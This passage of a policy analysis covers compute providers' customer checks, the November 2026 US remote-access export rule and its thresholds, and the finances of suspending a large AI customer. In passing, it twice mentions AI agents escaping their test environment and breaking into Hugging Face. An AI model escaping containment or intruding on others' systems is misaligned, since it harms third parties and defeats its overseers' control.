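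Checks by a neocloud are of little use if the neocloud itself is under suspicion, so its suppliers have to do the checking. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) cites business registry records showing that Megaspeed began in 2015 under another name, changed its name in March 2023, and belongs to Swiftdata, which was founded in October 2023. The same two people are the only listed officers of both firms. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in a year.

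A supplier should have wanted to know who owned Swiftdata and where the money came from, even though fast growth and a new holding company can be innocent. Instead, Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which apparently counts from the 2023 relaunch. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records.

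### Why the next cases may be harder

A provider that checked customers only against the Entity List would have cleared INF Tech, Apex and the institute that wanted 4,000 chips, because none of them was listed when it placed its order. Looking up owners and parent companies would have worked better, because Spring and Apex were subsidiaries of famous companies and INF Tech used its own name.

Internet addresses are an unreliable clue to who a customer is. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models in local data centers and take the models home. Someone watching for connections from China might have seen nothing unusual.

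Identifying customers may be harder than these cases suggest. Renting the chips was legal, so the customers had little reason to hide their identities well, and any that did are less likely to have appeared in the news. Many such rentals now need an American license, so a developer that expects to be refused one has a reason to use nominees and unconnected companies. Findley and colleagues tested banks with similar shell companies, and the banks did badly.

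### What a name tells a regulator

Verification is still useful for finding hidden developers. It makes hiding harder, because a front company then needs a credible owner, a source of funds and a project that fits its order. It also helps when a developer splits its work among several neoclouds through subsidiaries. If every neocloud records each customer's ultimate parent, a regulator can add the orders together, unless no one can find a common owner.

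Identity checks would tell a regulator almost nothing new about OpenAI or Anthropic. CoreWeave could answer most of the questions in the table for either company in an afternoon, but the regulator would already know the answers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the customer's identity wasn't in doubt. The useful questions were what the agents were doing and whether OpenAI had them under control, which nobody could learn from incorporation documents.

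Known developers sometimes rent through other companies. If OpenAI uses CoreWeave's machines under a contract with Microsoft, a regulator could ask Microsoft who the final user is and learn which neocloud's records to request. But the regulator could also ask OpenAI where it trains its models, and OpenAI would take a considerable risk by lying.

### Cost, privacy and lost business

Customer checks add proportionally more to the cost of small orders, because checking a company doesn't get cheaper when it orders less. If a check cost $300, it would be negligible on a $100 million contract but two and a half times the $120 bill for renting eight chips for five hours at $3 per chip per hour. The marketplace would have to raise its prices, absorb the loss or turn such customers away.

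The usual answer is to check only large customers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Commerce Department, supported a threshold of 10^26 operations for this purpose. It also proposed that providers report every six months how much compute they had sold to each region, so that officials could notice a sudden increase in smaller orders. A threshold would have let Shenzhen University through. That is acceptable if the aim is to find frontier developers, since nobody trains a frontier model for $28,000, but it is a serious gap if the aim is to enforce export controls against every restricted customer.

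A second objection concerns privacy. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* replies that verification would not show the government what customers store or run, and that banks already report similar information. This reply is reasonable for names and owners, but less convincing for the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. According to Allison and Triolo, that rule would also have required providers to report the expected size and dates of foreign customers' large training runs, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that such reporting threatened privacy and trade secrets.

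Heim and Egan argue that controls based on compute use need not sacrifice privacy, since providers already collect usage data for billing. But giving that data to a government is a new step, and a foreign company might reasonably object. Neoclouds could avoid much of this problem by releasing records only when an investigator asks about a particular company.

Stricter checks might also send customers to countries with fewer rules. Heim and Egan warned that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and they recommended restricting only listed entities at first. The later cases partly support this worry. Indosat is Indonesian, Nscale is British and Megaspeed is Singaporean, so a duty that applied only to American cloud companies would have missed all three.

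All three were renting out Nvidia chips, though, and the United States can attach conditions to the sale and use of those chips wherever they are. A neocloud that refused the conditions would have trouble finding equally good hardware. But enforcing them may require help from the country where the neocloud operates. Singapore has said that it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although its police are investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of Singapore's own laws.

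Allison and Triolo suggest instead that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. A compute provider would only confirm that its customer had filed a report. Foreign companies would have less reason to avoid American providers, and fewer trade secrets would reach Washington. But a developer could still avoid the system by renting compute in a country that hadn't joined, and Allison and Triolo expect bringing in China to be a significant challenge.

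## What does the law already require of compute providers?

The law requires very little of compute providers, and most of what it requires is new. American officials and lawmakers spent nearly six years on measures to make these companies identify or report their customers, but almost none took effect. The exception is the remote-access rule of November 2026. It requires compute providers outside the United States to find out whether a customer belongs to a company from China or another listed country, but not whether the customer is building something dangerous.

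### The earlier attempts

| Measure | What it asked of compute providers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2021 | Verify foreign customers' identities | Apparently still in force, but no final rule seems to have carried it out |
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Report foreign customers' large training runs, and report very large clusters | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
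| Proposed KYC rule, January 2024 | Identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and report their large training runs | Apparently never finished |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Identify large customers, keep records and be able to shut down their work | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Accept limits on where they could put advanced chips | The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026 |
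| Remote Access Security Act | Follow whatever rules the Commerce Department wrote under it | The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate apparently hasn't |

In 2021, in one of the last acts of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Allison and Triolo trace the order to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia entered American government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. The industry objected, and work on the rule stalled early in the Biden administration.

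President Biden's 2023 order revived the plan and extended it to AI training. It also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second (about 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed) to tell the government its location and total computing power, whether or not foreigners were involved. A neocloud with such a cluster would have had to report the machines, but not who was renting them or for what purpose.

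The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal detailed the rules for foreign customers. Besides requiring identity checks and training reports, it would let the government take "special measures" against malicious hackers and against customers in countries with a history of sponsoring them. Officials could order a provider to close such a customer's account or refuse to open one. The department meant to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but American cloud companies still had none of these duties in spring 2026.

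SB 1047 went further than the federal measures because it also covered American customers. It applied to anyone operating a cluster of the size set in Biden's order. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the machines for. The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep these records for seven years, and give them to California's attorney general on request. It had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

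That combination is close to what Egan and Heim had proposed, but with a state official in place of a federal unit. Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was to a different part of the bill. He thought it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller models might be just as dangerous. But the narrower law that California passed a year later binds only developers and leaves out the bill's duties on cluster operators.

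The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country. Large cloud companies could have avoided most of the paperwork by accepting, in advance, conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. An approved company would have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one, and some companies couldn't have placed more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of close allies. The government might have learned a good deal from the rule about where cloud companies kept their chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it.

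All the export measures had to deal with the bureau's opinion that selling computing power over a network isn't an export. The bureau gave this opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Because of this opinion, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't buy.

Congress could change this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the act would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or the cloud. This would probably require checks like those in KYC rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. The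 Senate has its own version, S. 3519, which still needed a vote and the president's signature when Wise wrote *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). By November the Commerce Department had written a rule under its existing powers without waiting for Congress. Other bills would give Congress a veto over some chip sales, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes, but that veto wouldn't require compute providers to check their customers.

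### How the remote-access rule works

The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Under a new section of the export regulations, 744.24, a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will provide a lot of computing power to customers from the listed countries. The same requirement applies to moving chips from one foreign country to another or transferring them within one. The rule doesn't prohibit renting chips to Chinese companies, and it leaves part of the 2009 opinion in place.

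The listed countries are Macau and "Country Group D:5", the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. China, including Hong Kong, matters most here. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the text of the rule, applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer comes from. Some early reports, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), instead described the rule as covering data centers inside embargoed countries.

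Under the rule, a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. For example, the customer on paper in Nscale's contract with ByteDance, which predates the rule, was a Singapore company called Spring. Spring would count as Chinese because its ultimate parent, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. A Singapore company with a large Chinese shareholder but a Singaporean parent would not, although the neocloud is supposed to look into such ownership as well.

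Next, Nscale would have to add up the computing power of the 2,304 chips in the contract. The license requirement starts above 12 million TPP, the export-control measure of chip speed. The chips total about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

Nscale would then have to ask what the chips were for. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products that an online shop displays or the videos that appear in a social media feed. This exemption could matter a great deal because ByteDance owns TikTok. Nscale wouldn't need a license if ByteDance used the chips only to select videos, but it would if ByteDance used them to train a large language model. A neocloud renting out bare metal couldn't tell the difference, so it would have to rely on what ByteDance told it.

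The neocloud's responsibility also depends on what it knows. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. Morgan Lewis reported in February 2026 that the bureau was putting more weight on this full definition. Compute providers therefore have less reason to avoid learning about their customers' activities than internet companies had after the CompuServe and Prodigy cases, because a neocloud can't protect itself simply by not asking who owns Spring.

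The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", covering direct and indirect ownership. This duty is looser than a bank's. The remote-access rule seems to have no equivalent of the suspicious activity reports that banks must file, so a neocloud that turns away a suspicious customer may not have to tell anyone.

If the neocloud does need a license, the bureau decides case by case. The requirement applies even if the chips arrived legally. A data center that starts by serving European banks and later switches to a Chinese developer needs a license at that point, and so does a company that obtained the chips secondhand. According to Morrison Foerster, building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the rule removes export law's usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American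 content.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a neocloud that expects to buy new chips every year, but less serious to one that already has all the chips it wants.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Indosat, which rented chips to INF Tech in Jakarta, would now need permission to buy more even if all its customers were Indonesian. The license requirement should help where the bureau doubts that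 customer checks will be honest, because officials can examine the buyer before the chips leave.

The rule appears not to cover data centers in the United States. Chips that stay there are never exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rented them in Texas seems to fall outside section 744.24. The bureau's stated aim is to control overseas data centers, and covering American ones would require a law like the Remote Access Security Act. Without such a law, a customer that a Norwegian neocloud has to refuse might legally turn to an American one, if no other restriction applies.

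### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives about 758 H100s. For the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, it takes only 333 chips.

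To compare this with safety laws, which mostly count the total FLOP of a training run, we have to turn the speed into an amount of work. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40% utilization, a year of continuous work would produce

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

or roughly 10^25. With 8-bit numbers the total would be about twice that.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A customer exactly at the export threshold would take about 13 months to reach that total using 16-bit numbers. California and New York set their thresholds for developers at 10^26 FLOP, as Biden's order did, and the same customer would need more than ten years to reach that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much computing power as this customer at the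 end of 2025.

The export rule has a far lower threshold than the safety rules, which suits its purpose. The bureau wants to limit what Chinese companies can do with American chips in general, including running finished models, even if those companies are nowhere near the frontier. The same threshold would be too low for finding dangerous training runs, because a few hundred chips is an ordinary order for a startup, a university or a drug company.

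The earlier rental cases show how the threshold would work in practice.

| Order | Approximate TPP, in millions | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University's $28,000 account, as 10 H100s for a month | 0.16 | About 1% |
| University of Science and Technology of China, 4,000 A100s | 20 | 1.7 times |
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 | 7 times |
| ByteDance through Spring, 2,304 B200s | 83 | 7 times |
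| Apex, 440 systems, if each held 72 Blackwell chips | 1,140 | 95 times |

(I've assumed that all the Blackwell chips are as fast as a B200.) The threshold catches every large order on the list and misses only the university's small account. It would have caught the order for 4,000 A100s only if the data center was outside China. The documents didn't include its location, but older controls already covered shipments of those chips to China.

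A customer could still stay below the threshold by splitting its order. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. That clearly covers one company's data centers running as a single cloud, but it's less clear whether it covers ten unrelated neoclouds whose machines are connected by a customer's own software. If it doesn't, the customer could get slightly less than 12 million TPP from each and, at some extra cost, perform almost 10^26 FLOP in a year without any of them needing a license.

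The rule also leaves some doubt about whose use counts toward the threshold. Parts of its introduction refer to computing power for "an entity" from a listed country, and others to "companies". Suppose a neocloud has ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each. Each customer uses 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they use 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster seems to read the rule as counting all such access at a data center, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's. The firm lists the threshold and the method of adding sites together among the main issues for public comment. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027.

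### The first two weeks

The market reacted within days. Thousands of Nvidia B300 chips went up for sale, many of them meant for data centers serving Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). One seller, GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Data centers in Asia also began looking for American customers. The chief executive of Liquid Compute said they were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*).

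B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. The rule had been in force for only a week of that month, and rental prices often fall as supply grows, so it's hard to know how much of the drop the rule caused. But together with the resales, the drop suggests that some neoclouds had been counting on Chinese demand and now have to replace it. Some of Nvidia's distributors go further than the rule by refusing to supply neoclouds that rent to any Chinese company, much as banks drop whole classes of risky customers.

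Chinese developers may still have access to the chips. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported that vendors in Shenzhen openly offer B300 servers for up to $3.4 million, five or six times the American price. One vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. The high price is evidence that the export controls make chips scarce in China, but it also gives smugglers a large reward. The remote-access rule could increase that reward by removing the legal alternative. Unlike a smuggled chip, a rented one stays in a data center where somebody can cut off the customer.

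This is a drawback of the rule, though its size depends on how many chips smugglers can move. Carrying a few servers across a border is much easier than supplying tens of thousands of chips with the power and networking that a frontier cluster needs. The rule may therefore limit the largest Chinese training runs more than it keeps chips from smaller users.

### Legal and practical doubts

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion will presumably argue that they imported the chips lawfully and sold a service that the bureau had said was outside its control. The firm also raises questions about how the 90-day deadline fits with the exemption for recommender systems. A neocloud that believes its Chinese customer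 runs only a shopping site may not know whether it has to apply for anything by February.

The government also wrote the rule in an unusual way. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that he had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau didn't write. The government put the rule into force before asking for comments. Opponents can object to this, but they may have little basis for a lawsuit, because the 2018 law behind the rule exempts export controls from most of the usual requirements for making regulations.

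The haste probably matters more for how well the rule works. Compute providers know things that the Treasury doesn't, such as how customers connect rented clusters and what a bare-metal provider can observe. Consultation might have revealed the problem with recommender systems before the rule took effect. The Commerce Department was emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis from a week earlier for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. That approach is risky when most of the companies doing the checking are new to it. Many neoclouds didn't exist four years ago, whereas large banks have had decades to learn what regulators want from their analysts.

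Enforcement abroad will be harder still. The bureau can't station examiners in a Norwegian data center, as American regulators do in the largest banks. It can deny companies future chips and put them on the Entity List, and under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licensing requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. These penalties are strong, but they depend on someone discovering the breach. China has also threatened countermeasures, so a neocloud with business there could get into trouble with the Chinese government for obeying the American rule.

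### No duty to report on safety

If a Chinese company wants 400 B200s from a neocloud in Norway to run a weather model, the neocloud needs a license, because the chips total 14.4 million TPP. If OpenAI wants 100,000 of the same chips to train its next model, the neocloud can meet its obligations by confirming that OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and no Chinese parent. It doesn't have to ask how large the training run will be, whether OpenAI has tested the model, or what will happen if the model's agents get out of their test environment, as agents did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

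No law in force in the United States, the European Union, Britain or China appears to require a compute provider to report on the safety of a domestic frontier developer's work. The newer American state laws and the EU's AI Act put their safety duties on developers. Compute providers do have other legal duties, some of them fairly similar to such a reporting requirement.

- In the United States, online service providers must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but the law doesn't make them search for it. There is no similar duty for dangerous AI training.
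- In the EU, cloud companies and data center operators must report serious security incidents affecting their own services. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting company must also tell the police if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A neocloud that learned that a customer was using its machines to plan an attack might have to report it. A developer that trains a powerful model carelessly probably isn't committing such a crime, and a bare-metal provider wouldn't know about it anyway.
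- Britain has similar incident-reporting rules for large cloud companies, and no general law on frontier AI.
- Chinese law requires network operators to verify users' identities for many services, and to stop and report illegal content. Its rules on generative AI apply mainly to the companies that offer AI services to the public. This gives Chinese officials more information about who is using a cloud, but it doesn't make the cloud company assess whether a model is dangerous.

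A government can usually get a compute provider's records with a court order or something similar. But it first has to suspect a particular developer and know which provider to ask.

In the United States, the gap comes partly from the laws officials have used. The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president special powers against foreign threats. Allison and Triolo noted concerns that overusing this law could provoke a court challenge and weaken the sanctions that depend on it. Even without a challenge, the law offers little basis for making CoreWeave report on OpenAI, another American company. The remote-access rule has the same limit because it relies on export law, and an American company training a model in Texas isn't exporting anything.

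Biden's order got around this by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from American industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement that part of the order. It would have required regular reports from developers on their training runs and safety tests, and from cluster owners on their machines. The department never finished the rule. Even if it had, a neocloud would have had no duty to tell the government if a customer's report was wrong.

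## What would a neocloud lose by enforcing rules against its customers?

Suppose Congress required CoreWeave to suspend any developer that broke a safety rule, and OpenAI broke one. CoreWeave would stop earning money on chips it had bought mostly on credit, but it would still owe its lenders. Its loss would depend on the terms of the loans and how quickly it could find another customer for the chips.

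### How a contract becomes a loan

A neocloud usually can't afford a large cluster until a customer has promised to pay for it, so it borrows against the promise. The figures below are invented, but the terms resemble those of CoreWeave's loans.

1. A developer signs a take-or-pay contract for a cluster, at $1 billion a year for five years.
2. The neocloud creates a subsidiary to hold this one deal. The subsidiary pledges the contract and the chips to lenders, who can take them over if it stops paying.
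3. The equipment costs $2.5 billion. The lenders provide $2 billion at about 8% interest, and the neocloud finds the other $500 million itself.
4. The subsidiary installs the chips, and the developer starts paying into an account set up for the deal.
5. Of the $1 billion that arrives each year, about $300 million covers electricity, rent and staff, and $500 million goes to the lenders. The parent company gets the remaining $200 million.

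*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on the company's filings, lists seven loans of this kind at the end of September 2026, totaling about $17.6 billion. CoreWeave also had about $29 billion of other debt, mostly bonds and credit from equipment suppliers, which the parent company has to repay. The parent depends partly on money left over from the individual deals.

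Suppose the neocloud suspends the developer, and the developer stops paying. Even under a take-or-pay contract, the developer has a good argument for not paying while the machines are switched off. If running costs stay the same, a 73-day suspension uses up the parent's $200 million for the year, and a longer one leaves the deal unable to cover its loan.

Some loans would cause trouble sooner. According to Cape Fear Advisors, two of CoreWeave's older loans adjust their repayments so that the expected cash from the contracts stays at 1.4 times the remaining loan payments. The invented deal starts at that ratio, with $700 million a year after running costs and $500 million due to the lenders. If the developer responded to the suspension by getting out of a tenth of its contract, the cash would fall to $600 million, which supports payments of only $429 million. The neocloud would then have to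 repay about a seventh of the loan early.

CoreWeave repays its newer loans on a monthly schedule fixed at signing, so it owes the same amount even if a customer doesn't pay. One older loan has a clause that keeps repayments from falling when a customer's contract shrinks, unless the lenders agree.

The damage could easily spread beyond the subsidiary, because the parent company fully guarantees five of the seven loans and part of a sixth. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself for $41.6 billion of its $46.9 billion of debt. Outsiders can't calculate how long a suspension could last before each loan went into default, because CoreWeave omits the repayment schedules from the loan agreements it publishes.

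### A few customers pay most of the bills

Losing one customer is a serious matter for a neocloud because it has so few large ones.

| Neocloud | Period | Largest customer's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 2025 | 67% (Microsoft) |
| CoreWeave | Third quarter of 2026 | 30% (unnamed) |
| Nebius | Third quarter of 2026 | 33% (unnamed) |
| Nscale | 2025 | 73% (ByteDance, through Spring) |

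The 2026 figures come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an investors' guide to the companies' filings. CoreWeave's second-largest customer that quarter accounted for another 24%. The filing identifies customers only by letters, which can change between periods, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft is still the largest.

CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 30% of its revenue, or about $1.1 billion in three months. In the same quarter, CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million and owed $846 million in interest, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). If that customer had paid nothing, and CoreWeave had saved running costs equal to a fifth of the lost revenue, the quarter's loss would have grown from $709 million to about $1.6 billion.

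CoreWeave is less dependent on any one customer than it used to be. At the start of 2025, a single customer accounted for 85% of its backlog, the business it has signed but not yet delivered. CoreWeave reported that by the end of the year, no customer accounted for more than 35%. The backlog has since doubled to $132.5 billion. In November 2025, CoreWeave put its latest order from Meta at up to $14.2 billion and its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion. Unless OpenAI has signed more since then, its contracts make up at most 17% of the backlog.

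A neocloud could still lose future orders by enforcing rules against a customer. About 90% of the growth in CoreWeave's revenue over the year to the third quarter of 2026 came from existing customers. A developer that felt CoreWeave had treated it unfairly could serve out its contract and give the next one to Oracle. CoreWeave warns investors in its annual report that even "alleged or perceived failures to satisfy contractual requirements" could harm the business. A suspension that the customer disputed would fit that description, even if a court later sided with CoreWeave.

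Smaller neoclouds are probably more exposed to losing a single customer. Anthropic has committed about $35 billion to Lambda, an amount equal to more than a quarter of CoreWeave's backlog. Lambda is a much smaller company than CoreWeave, so Anthropic probably dominates its plans. Nscale's $45 billion from Anthropic may make it less dependent on ByteDance, but partly by making it dependent on Anthropic instead.

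### When the customer is also the lender

Customers increasingly pay CoreWeave in advance. In the third quarter of 2026, the money it held for services it hadn't yet supplied rose by $2.13 billion. Its operating cash flow, the cash the business generated before buying equipment, was $1.98 billion. By these figures, which Global Data Center Hub took from the quarterly results, CoreWeave's operations would have used up cash without the advances.

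One reason was that other customers' unpaid bills grew by $1.74 billion in the same quarter, so this may not be the normal pattern. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter shows advances adding just $575 million to an operating cash flow of $2.98 billion. But the company seems to be moving toward more prepayment. Its managers said customers had prepaid on 70% of its 2026 deals, and that the company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, around two and a half times the third quarter's revenue. More than $3 billion of that $9 billion relates to machines already running.

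A customer due to pay $1 billion next month has a lot of influence over a neocloud that needs the money to buy chips. The customer can delay the payment without threatening anyone, by asking its lawyers to review the contract again.

Prepayment should make enforcement easier, because CoreWeave already has the customer's money and the customer doesn't yet have the computing. But a suspended customer would probably demand a refund, and CoreWeave might struggle to pay it. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave owed customers $7.5 billion in prepaid services and had $2.2 billion in unrestricted cash.

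Some of CoreWeave's business partners are also shareholders. In early 2025 it gave OpenAI $350 million of its stock, about 2% of the company, recorded in the 10-Q as a "contract incentive". If OpenAI has kept the shares, it has a small reason not to punish CoreWeave for a suspension, because it gains when CoreWeave does well. Nvidia, which makes all of CoreWeave's AI chips, bought another $2 billion of stock in 2026. The prepayments matter more than either stake, because CoreWeave's building plans depend on them.

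### Is the penalty bigger than the loss?

A neocloud that thinks only about money will enforce a rule against a customer if

chance of being caught × penalty > profit lost by enforcing.

The left side is the neocloud's expected cost of ignoring the breach. To estimate the right side, assume that OpenAI pays the full $22.4 billion at $4.48 billion a year for five years, and that CoreWeave discovers a serious breach at the end of the first year. Assume also that when the chips are idle, CoreWeave avoids costs equal to 20% of the revenue, mostly for electricity. The calculation excludes tax and does not discount future amounts.

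| What happens after CoreWeave enforces the rule | Profit lost | Penalty needed if the chance of being caught is 10% | Penalty needed if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI loses access for a week and stays | $69 million | $690 million | $138 million |
| OpenAI leaves, and a new customer pays the same price after six months | $1.8 billion | $18 billion | $3.6 billion |
| OpenAI leaves, and a new customer pays 20% less after six months | $4.9 billion | $49 billion | $9.9 billion |
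| OpenAI leaves, and nobody replaces it | $14.3 billion | $143 billion | $28.7 billion |
| OpenAI leaves, and a new customer pays 25% more after three months | None (a gain of $3.3 billion) | None | None |

A penalty the size of TD Bank's, about $3 billion in total, would be enough to make CoreWeave suspend OpenAI for a week, but not to make it give up the contract and lose six months' income, even with a 50% chance of being caught.

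The largest penalties in the table are also impossible to collect. CoreWeave's shares were worth $22.4 billion on November 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026), which is coincidentally also the size of OpenAI's contracts. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a threatened fine of $143 billion would worry them no more than one of $22.4 billion. If no other customer would take OpenAI's place, even a fine that took the whole company would be enough only if the chance of being caught were above 64%.

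Nobody knows what that chance would be, because no such duty exists yet. It could easily be low, since a neocloud renting out bare metal can say, usually truthfully, that it noticed nothing. Raising the chance from 10% to 50% has the same effect in the formula as making the fine five times bigger. A neocloud can pay so little compared with what it might lose, which is another reason to prefer frequent inspections to enormous fines.

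The formula also assumes that the neocloud is sure about the breach. In practice, it might have only a power reading that looks like training, from a customer that had promised to run only inference. If there is a 30% chance that the customer has an innocent explanation, a neocloud that acts risks losing the same contract, and possibly paying damages, over a breach that never happened. It will want strong evidence before it acts against a customer of this size.

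By contrast, a large neocloud has no strong financial reason to protect a small, suspicious customer such as a hidden developer. Suppose a shell company rents 1,000 H100s from CoreWeave at $3 an hour each. The shell company pays $26 million a year, or less than 0.2% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If CoreWeave cuts off this customer and takes ten weeks to find another, it loses about $4 million. If CoreWeave had a 10% chance of being caught keeping the customer, any fine above $40 million would make enforcement worthwhile.

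A single customer could provide nearly all the income of a firm with one room of chips. A $40 million fine might be more than such a firm could ever pay.

### Could another customer take the machines?

The bottom row of the table described the 2026 market fairly well. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave's capacity was sold out, that its prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs", and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. On the next quarter's call, managers said that prices had risen by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, or about 38% in total. These were comments to investors rather than a published price index, but if they are roughly right, CoreWeave could have replaced a customer on a 2025 contract with one that paid more.

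Scarcity also weakens a customer's threat to leave. A developer that loses a cluster when every provider is sold out can't quickly replace it, and its rivals keep training in the meantime. A contract that runs to 2031 makes leaving even harder. During a shortage, a neocloud might therefore have the stronger bargaining position, even against OpenAI.

One weakness of this argument is that only a few companies could take over a whole cluster of 50,000 chips. CoreWeave could divide it among smaller customers, but lenders care a lot about who is paying. Cape Fear Advisors found that the interest on CoreWeave's deal loans ranged from 2.25 to 13 percentage points above a benchmark rate. The highest rate was for "non-investment-grade" loans, which presumably depend on customers whom lenders trust less. On a $2 billion loan, the difference between the lowest and highest rates is $215 million a year.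 So a new customer could pay the same rent as OpenAI and still leave CoreWeave worse off, if the lenders had to approve the change and asked for better terms in return.

Neoclouds may be growing less dependent on individual customers for financing. In the third quarter CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter contracts, which suggests that some lenders no longer require a well-known customer with a five-year commitment. The more a neocloud can borrow against general demand for chips, the less it will be hurt by losing any one customer.

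Prices can also fall, as they did for B300s around the time the remote-access rule took effect. If supply catches up with demand, CoreWeave is more likely to face the situation in the third or fourth row of the table. A law that lasted ten years would have to work in those conditions as well as in a boom.

### What lenders would want

Lenders might favor neoclouds that obey the law. A neocloud that can't buy more chips, or whose managers are under criminal investigation, is a worse borrower than one that has lost a customer. Loan agreements commonly require the borrower to follow the law, which gives lenders a reason to ask who the neocloud's customers are and what they plan to do.

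But lenders' interests change once they have made the loan. In the invented deal, they receive $500 million a year for as long as the developer pays. A suspension puts that income at risk immediately, while a penalty for failing to suspend might come years later, after the developer has paid off most of the loan. Lenders might therefore prefer that the neocloud write to the developer instead of suspending its service. This is only an inference from their incentives, because there doesn't seem to be any case in which a neocloud's lenders had to make that choice.

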